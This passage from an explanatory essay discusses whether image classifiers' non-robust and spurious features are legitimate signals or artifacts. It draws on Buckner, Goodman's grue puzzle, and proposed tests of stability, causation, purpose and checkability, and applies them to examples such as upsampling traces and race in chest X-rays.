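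The principle is also hard to refute. If non-robust features were superficial and robust ones were not, adversarial training should improve accuracy on altered images in general. In Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison, adversarial training lowered accuracy on corrupted images. Gilmer and Hendrycks can reply that the network has learned new superficial statistics, but they could say the same of any failure. The principle also doesn't explain all adversarial examples, because Nakkiran's perturbations exploit no predictive statistic that could stop being predictive.

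In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) define spurious features as those whose link to the label tends to change when real-world data shift, such as background, texture and secondary objects. Texture is a doubtful example, because the ImageNet frequency search suggested that it helps on some kinds of altered pictures and hurts on others.

### Artifacts and the riddle of induction

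Buckner objected to classifying features as either signal or noise. A feature that predicts the labels of new pictures isn't random noise, but it may still be an artifact. His simplest example is lens flare, the bright patches that a strong light leaves in a photograph. A flare shows where the light source is, but its shape depends partly on the lens, and no object in the scene looks like it.

Ringing is an artifact that a sharp filter leaves beside an edge. The overshoots show that an edge is nearby, but it would be wrong to read them as real brightness. Buckner concludes that people need to know an artifact's origin to use it without being misled. Nobody knows the origin of most non-robust features, so he would neither discard them nor trust them yet.

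He connects this to a puzzle posed by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet only the first seems a reasonable prediction. Goodman attributed this to habit, since people have long used "green" and never "grue". The philosopher W. V. Quine added that evolution shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive.

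Training pictures support "dogs have ears like these" and "dogs have this faint pattern" equally well. People may prefer the explanation about ears because of how humans evolved, and networks don't share that history. Quine expected mature sciences to outgrow the everyday sense of similarity, so unfamiliarity alone is no reason to reject a feature. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. Buckner speculates that AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, may owe some of its success to patterns that people cannot grasp.

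The parallel is loose because green and grue both fit every emerald until the date arrives, so no experiment before then can separate them. Researchers can already separate ears from a faint pattern by changing one and leaving the other alone, as in the fixed-target set. But they can't learn from an experiment which changes are worth testing, and philosophy has no agreed rule for that either. Scholz (2024), in *Conceptual Spaces*, notes that philosophers have proposed many solutions since 1955 and that the problem persists.

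Buckner also relies on a loose reading of "non-robust" as incomprehensible to people. The formal definition concerns only the effect of a small perturbation. For example, the two flat greys in the first section's table differ visibly, yet the difference is non-robust.

He proposes three ways to sort artifacts from features worth keeping:

- Classify the useful but fragile features and find out which design choices in a network produce each kind.
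- Look for the same feature with several unlike methods, since an artifact of one method should not appear in the others.
- Intervene on the feature and see whether anything in the world changes.

Evidence is mixed on whether different methods find the same non-robust features. Networks of five architectures learned from the same fixed-target dataset, which suggests that the features are not quirks of one architecture. But Li and colleagues found that the features were of little use to networks trained without labels. Buckner anticipated this difficulty, arguing that researchers can't know which choices to vary until they know which ones create a feature.

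The best reply to Buckner starts from his own concession that whether something counts as an artifact depends on one's purpose. A photographer may want to remove lens flares, but the director J. J. Abrams wanted them in his *Star Trek* films. Calling a feature an artifact therefore doesn't settle whether to use it. A theory of how a feature arises is still valuable, because it predicts when the feature will disappear.

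### Four tests

These positions suggest four tests for a signal that a network uses:

- Stability: the signal keeps predicting the label under the shifts that the task has to cover. This is the concern of Gilmer and Hendrycks.
- Causal link: the thing that the label names produces the signal. This adapts Buckner's proposal to intervene.
- Purpose: relying on the signal serves the reason for doing the task. Ilyas and colleagues showed that accuracy on a dataset leaves this open.
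- Openness to checking: people can find out what the signal is, where it comes from and when it fails, even if they can't see it. This answers the worry of Ilyas and colleagues about explanations and Buckner's about origins.

Published research relies on some of these criteria much more than others. Of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang analysed, 126 judged correlations by whether they generalise, 104 by relevance to the task, 80 by whether they cause harm and 53 by whether a person would use them. Only 12 used a causal definition. Some papers used more than one criterion. Relevance, harm and resemblance to people are all questions of purpose.

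In most image tasks, causation runs from the labelled thing to its features and then to the pixels, as from a dog to its ears to the pixels that show them. The causal test therefore has to ask whether the labelled thing produced the signal. Statisticians usually call a link causal if changing one thing changes the other, but applying that rule from signal to label would reject ears, because a dog that loses its ears is still a dog.

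Even then, the signal may not be reliable. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) considers a chain in which A causes B and B causes C. A model can predict B from C, but the prediction is not always safe. The paper attributes the failure to a change in B, but C would change along with B. The prediction fails when something other than B changes C. For example, resizing a generated picture changes its upsampling trace, but the picture is still a generated one.

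### Where the tests disagree

A signal can be stable without being causal. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The moon's phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so a model could predict the tides fairly well from the light, although the light has no effect on the sea.

A stable signal can also work against the purpose of the task. Minority groups receive a lot of online abuse, so messages that mention them are more likely to be abusive. A moderation system that uses this correlation will penalise harmless messages, including messages from people who describe themselves as gay or lesbian. The correlation is real, so more data from the same platforms would not remove it.

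Bell and Wang list four complaints about the hospital token that a network used to predict pneumonia: it is irrelevant to the disease, it doesn't carry over to other hospitals, no doctor would use it, and it could harm patients. If a faint pattern in lung tissue predicted pneumonia correctly at every hospital, doctors wouldn't use it, because they couldn't see it, but patients would want the better diagnosis. Resemblance to human judgement is a poor test in medicine, where developers often hope their models will do better than doctors.

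When the tests conflict, the model's purpose must take priority because it determines what the label means and which distribution shifts matter. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* illustrates this with a model that sorts birds into landbirds and waterbirds. The background is a shortcut if the user wants to know the type of bird, but if the user wants to know the habitat, the model should rely on the background, and the bird becomes the shortcut.

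When there is no data for testing a model under a particular shift, it helps to ask whether a signal comes from the thing being labelled or from how the images were collected. A signal from the thing itself is more likely to survive the shift. Checking matters most when mistakes have serious consequences or someone has a reason to tamper with the signal.

### Five signals compared

The table applies the tests to five signals from earlier sections, each with a particular task. The verdicts would change with the task.

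| Signal and task | Stable | Causal link | Fits the purpose | Open to checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features, to name the object in a CIFAR-10 picture | on similar photographs | unknown, likely for some | depends on the use | poorly |
| A few texture frequencies, to recognise a class | in photographs, less so in art | often | depends on the class | yes |
| Upsampling trace, to detect generated images | until resizing or a new generator | yes | yes | yes |
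| File format, to detect generated images | no | no | no | yes |
| Race encoded in an X-ray, to diagnose disease | unknown | unclear | usually not | partly |

The non-robust features of CIFAR-10 remained predictive on a newly collected test set. They fail under attack by definition, and similar features in medical images mostly failed under noise and compression. Only those that are faint parts of the pictured object, rather than traces of the camera, would pass the causal test. These features look like legitimate signal for a program that sorts family photographs, but they are a weakness in a filter for banned images, because people trying to get banned images past it may use attacks.

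Texture frequencies reflect a real link between texture and class, since zebras do have stripes. But the network that labelled a person in zebra-print clothes "zebra" shows that stripes are not enough to identify the animal. For the class "window screen", texture is the relevant feature, because a fine regular mesh is most of what makes something a window screen. A frequency map alone can't distinguish the two cases.

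The upsampling trace has the clearest causal link of the five. The generator creates it, and the positions of its peaks follow from the arithmetic of enlargement. Buckner cites an early form of it, a visible checkerboard, as an artifact that engineers learned to explain and reduce. Generator developers see the pattern as a defect, but it is useful evidence for detecting generated images. The trace still fails the stability test in ordinary use, because sharing a picture can weaken it and a different final upsampling step can remove the excess high frequencies.

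A detector should therefore treat a strong trace as a reason to suspect a generator, though interpolated photographs can show something similar. A missing trace is only weak evidence that an image is genuine. The trace is also not a reliable sign of deception, because sharpening a genuine photograph with an AI tool may leave one, and putting a false caption under an untouched photograph does not.

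File format fails for a different reason. The compression marks are real, but they predict the label only because of how people built the training sets. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations created by data collection, like this one, from those that exist in the world. Grommelt and colleagues could remove the format difference by compressing every training picture equally, but stripes would still predict zebras however carefully people collected the pictures. File format is also the easiest of the five signals to check, so a signal isn't legitimate just because people can check it.

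Networks can predict a patient's recorded race from a chest X-ray, but that doesn't show that a network trained to diagnose disease uses that information. Nobody has established what in the X-ray carries it, and the heart ultrasound results only suggest where to look.

Even a stable link between race and a diagnosis could reflect unequal access to care, and a model that used it might repeat that inequality. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls such patterns historical biases, facts about the world that users may not want a model to reproduce. According to Bell and Wang, some developers avoid every correlation that involves a protected attribute such as race or gender, while others object only to those that cause harm.

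ShorT, a method described in the same survey of shortcuts, can show whether a medical model depends on such an attribute. It alters how strongly the model encodes race or age and measures the effect on accuracy and fairness. If fairness shifts with the encoding, the attribute is probably acting as a shortcut. If nothing changes, the model may contain the information without using it, in which case removing it would not protect anyone.
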